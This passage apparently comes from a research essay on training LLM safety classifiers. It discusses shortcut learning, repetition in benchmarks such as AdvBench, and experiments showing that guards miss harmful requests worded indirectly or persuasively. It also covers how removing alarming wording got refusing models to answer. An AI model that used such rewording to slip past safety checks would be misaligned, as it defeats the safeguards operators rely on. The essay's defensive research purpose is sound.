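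Telling questions from commands wouldn't help a guard interpret a novel verb, though. "Could you moop my piano upstairs?" and "Moop my piano upstairs" both have the caused-motion frame and ask for the same thing. A guard trained to treat questions as safer would be more likely to miss the first and flag the second, without using the frame to infer what "moop" means. A test of novel verbs could therefore make such a guard look worse than it is if it used only questions, or better if it used only commands.

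*Baszta* (2026) describes a related problem with a Polish safety classifier. The prompts in one test set were commands, while most of the training data consisted of statements. The developers used a language model to write harmful commands and added them to the training data. These commands and examples from two existing collections made up about 9% of the 26,248 training items. The additions should help the classifier recognise harmful commands, but if the data contain few harmless commands, it could also learn to treat commands as harmful.

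Shaib and colleagues found that models can associate a sequence of parts of speech with a subject area, and they recommend varying the syntax within each subject area. A guard's training data also need varied syntax within each label. If a dataset had equal numbers of questions and commands but nearly all the questions were safe, a guard could still learn to label text safe because it is phrased as a question.

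### Test sets with the same alarming words

Shortcuts of this kind are hard to notice if the test sets contain the same cues as the training data. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to test whether models refuse. They found that both rely far too much on words and phrases with openly negative connotations, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". They argue that people with bad intentions rarely state them so openly.

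They also used embeddings to compare the items within each collection. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were near-identical to another item at a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

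HarmBench was much less repetitive than AdvBench. At the threshold of 0.85, 16% of its items were duplicates, compared with 3.5% in a matching sample of GSM8K mathematics problems. When Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates for their own experiments, using a threshold of 0.9, they kept only 207 of AdvBench's items but all 200 of HarmBench's. The comparison with GSM8K may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a mathematics problem is usually a short story with its own people and objects, while a harmful request is often a single short sentence.

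Both authors work for Labelbox, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with free datasets. But their counts are easy to check, and the repetition in AdvBench is too extensive for that interest to explain. In their experiments, models that refused nearly all the original requests answered most of them once the alarming wording was removed.

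AdvBench and HarmBench are test sets, so their wording is not direct evidence of what guards or target models learned. Golchin and Wetter infer that developers' private training data probably contain similar cues, since the effect appeared in all ten models they tested on these two sets. That is plausible, but the models' behaviour could have other causes. It is more certain that weaknesses in one test set spread to others. StrongREJECT, for example, took 25 of its 313 items from AdvBench. A guard could do very well on such test sets by recognising alarming words, and its developers would have no reason to suspect that it might fail on an unfamiliar verb.

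### Training a guard on several wordings

Karne found that guards miss many harmful requests when the wording is indirect, then trained Qwen3Guard further on different combinations of examples. This experiment is the best evidence that training data can change how many such requests a guard misses. Karne used 450 of the study's 647 requests for training and the other 197 for testing. The main measure was recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma, the target model, had answered when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary messages.

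In the table, "three wordings" means each message appears in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The figures for the trained guards are averages over three runs.

| Further training | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives on indirect harmless messages | False positives on XSTest | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1% | under 1% | 44% |
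| Harmful requests in their original wording, with ordinary harmless messages | 42% | under 1% | 14% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, with ordinary harmless messages | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless messages, both in three wordings | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% |

More training on the original requests helped a little. Adding the rewordings raised recall to 98%, but the guard then also flagged 16% of harmless messages with indirect wording. Indirect wording had appeared only in harmful training examples, so the guard had learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless messages in the same three wordings almost eliminated these false positives, and recall was still 89%.

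Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern. Training on harmful rewordings raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but its false positive rate on indirect harmless messages reached 38%. When harmless rewordings were added, the false positive rate fell to 1% and recall was 91%.

The improvement from 24% to 89% probably overstates what an operator would gain. The test requests were new to the guard, but the same language model had reworded both them and the training requests in the same way, so the guard may partly have learned that model's style. Average recall rose by only 11 points on the 24 other test sets, which other researchers had written.

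Every trained version also wrongly flagged many more of XSTest's alarming-sounding but harmless questions than the original guard did. Even the version trained without rewordings flagged 14%, so the rewordings weren't the cause. The harmful training examples contained alarming words and the harmless ones hardly did, so the guard could take another shortcut and treat those words as a sign of harm.

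### Why more harmless examples backfired

The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that sound harmful. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a public collection for measuring unnecessary refusals, to two of the training sets. The version with rewordings on both sides still caught 91% of the answered indirect requests, but its average recall on the 24 other test sets fell from 55% to 44%, erasing its entire gain there. For the version trained on the original wordings, recall on the indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%.

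According to Karne, the cause is the style of the OR-Bench prompts, which tend to approach a harmful topic indirectly and were all labeled "safe" in training. The guard therefore learned to treat that style as safe, even in harmful requests, and many harmful requests in the other test sets are written in a similar style. The version with rewordings was also trained on indirect harmful requests, so it learned that indirect wording could go with either label. That protected it on requests like those in its training data, but apparently not on the less similar requests in other collections.

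Matching the two sides more closely worked better. Karne rewrote 450 harmless requests that contained alarming words, again in three wordings, and added them to the version with rewordings on both sides. Karne also added a term to the training objective that penalised the guard for changing its original scores on harmless messages. False positives on XSTest fell from 9% to 5%, and recall on the indirect requests was 88%. However, the guard caught 23% of requests that relied on persuasion, down from 36% before these additions.

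Including ordinary messages among the harmless examples also mattered. In another version, where all the harmless examples contained alarming words, the guard gave scores near the maximum to between 7% and 11% of ordinary chat messages. To keep false positives at 1%, Karne had to set the threshold so high that recall on the indirect requests dropped to 40%.

Karne sums up the lesson as "a style that appears under one label only becomes a shortcut". The experiment supports this rule well, since indirect wording became a sign of harm when only harmful examples used it and a sign of safety when only harmless examples did.

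### What developers already pair

Researchers have built matched examples for some time. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) used a language model to write pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that both began with "How to" and used the same verb. The final set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with nearly equal average lengths. The pairs were meant for studying how models represent harm, and they show that holding the verb and the sentence type constant is practical.

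*Granite Guardian* (2024) describes harmless training prompts based on the ten categories in XSTest, including figurative language and words with two meanings. These prompts teach a guard that a familiar word can have an unexpected sense, which helps with coercion but does not prepare the guard for an entirely new word.

The original Qwen3Guard also learned from pairs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 1.19 million examples, including pairs of harmless and harmful requests with the same structure and verb. One of the harmless requests is "How to make a cake". The pairs were meant to stop the guard from treating verbs like *make* as unsafe, but the guard still missed most of Karne's indirect requests.

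A likely reason is that both halves of such a pair name the object openly, so the guard learns to judge harm by the object rather than the verb. Qwen's developers also listed keywords for each category of harm and had a language model write prompts around them, which would reinforce this reliance on the object. This training would therefore help with novel verbs mainly where the object is distinctive.

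*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes the most systematic pairing. For each narrow category of harm, a language model wrote harmful requests and harmless counterparts that kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but had a legitimate purpose. The developers also varied the format and style of both kinds of request, so that these variations would not indicate the label. The smaller of the two guards, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven standard test sets, higher than any other open guard in the comparison.

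An early version of HaloGuard offers a warning for anyone who wants to add novel verbs to a training set. Its developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. As a result, the guard treated any non-Latin script as suspicious and classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers fixed this by also translating the matching harmless examples. A guard trained on invented verbs only in harmful requests would presumably make the same mistake with unknown words, including slang, technical terms and brand names.

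### Do safety datasets contain novel verbs?

None of these datasets appears to deliberately include invented verbs, and there is no known public safety dataset built around them. One may still exist, since developers do not always describe their data in detail. The closest material is in SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that includes versions in slang, uncommon dialects and technical language. Karne included these versions among the 24 other test sets. They test unusual vocabulary in general but do not keep the sentence frame constant while changing the verb.

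Real conversations must contain some slang verbs and nouns used as verbs. But developers now generate much of their safety data with language models, which can remove such words. HaloGuard's developers found that models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose when they translate, and had to tell them to keep the original tone. They also note that synthetic prompts often look tidier than real messages. Novel verbs are therefore probably even rarer in synthetic training data than in ordinary conversation.

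Guards have mostly learned nothing about novel verbs from their safety training, rather than something wrong, so they have to rely on the language model they were built from and on the rest of the message.

### What a better training set would need

If Karne's rule also holds for novel verbs, invented verbs and the frames in which they stand would have to appear under both labels. The removals firm could start with messages like these:

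| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar verb | Could you carry the piano past the sofa? | Could you carry the sofa past the piano? |
| Invented verb | Could you moop the piano past the sofa? | Could you moop the sofa past the piano? |

The two messages in each row contain exactly the same words, so neither a word list nor any sum of scores like LMI can distinguish them. The guard has to use the frame to identify which noun names the thing that moves. Pairs that only replaced the piano with a lamp would be easier to write, but the guard could classify them correctly by checking for the word *piano*.

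Even here, a guard could learn to refuse whenever a piano comes right after the verb. That rule would fail on "Could you moop us the piano?", where the recipient comes first. The training set would therefore need several frames. It should also include both questions and commands, so that sentence type does not become a shortcut again.

The training set would also need many invented verbs. If *moop* were the only one, the guard could memorise it as another word for *move*. A variety of verbs helped children learn the frame that Wonnacott and colleagues invented, and it may help a guard similarly. The verbs in the test messages should not occur in the training data.

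Such a set doesn't need to be large. Three frames, two sentence types, two labels and two kinds of verb (familiar and invented) make 24 combinations. At 50 messages each, the set would have 1,200 examples, less than half the number in Karne's main training runs. It would also need ordinary harmless messages, since Karne's guard did badly without them.

A guard trained this way is much less certain to cope with the novel verbs people really use. Karne's gains shrank considerably on other researchers' test sets, and a guard could likewise become good at *moop* without getting better at slang or nouns turned into verbs. A developer would therefore have to test it separately on each kind of novel verb.
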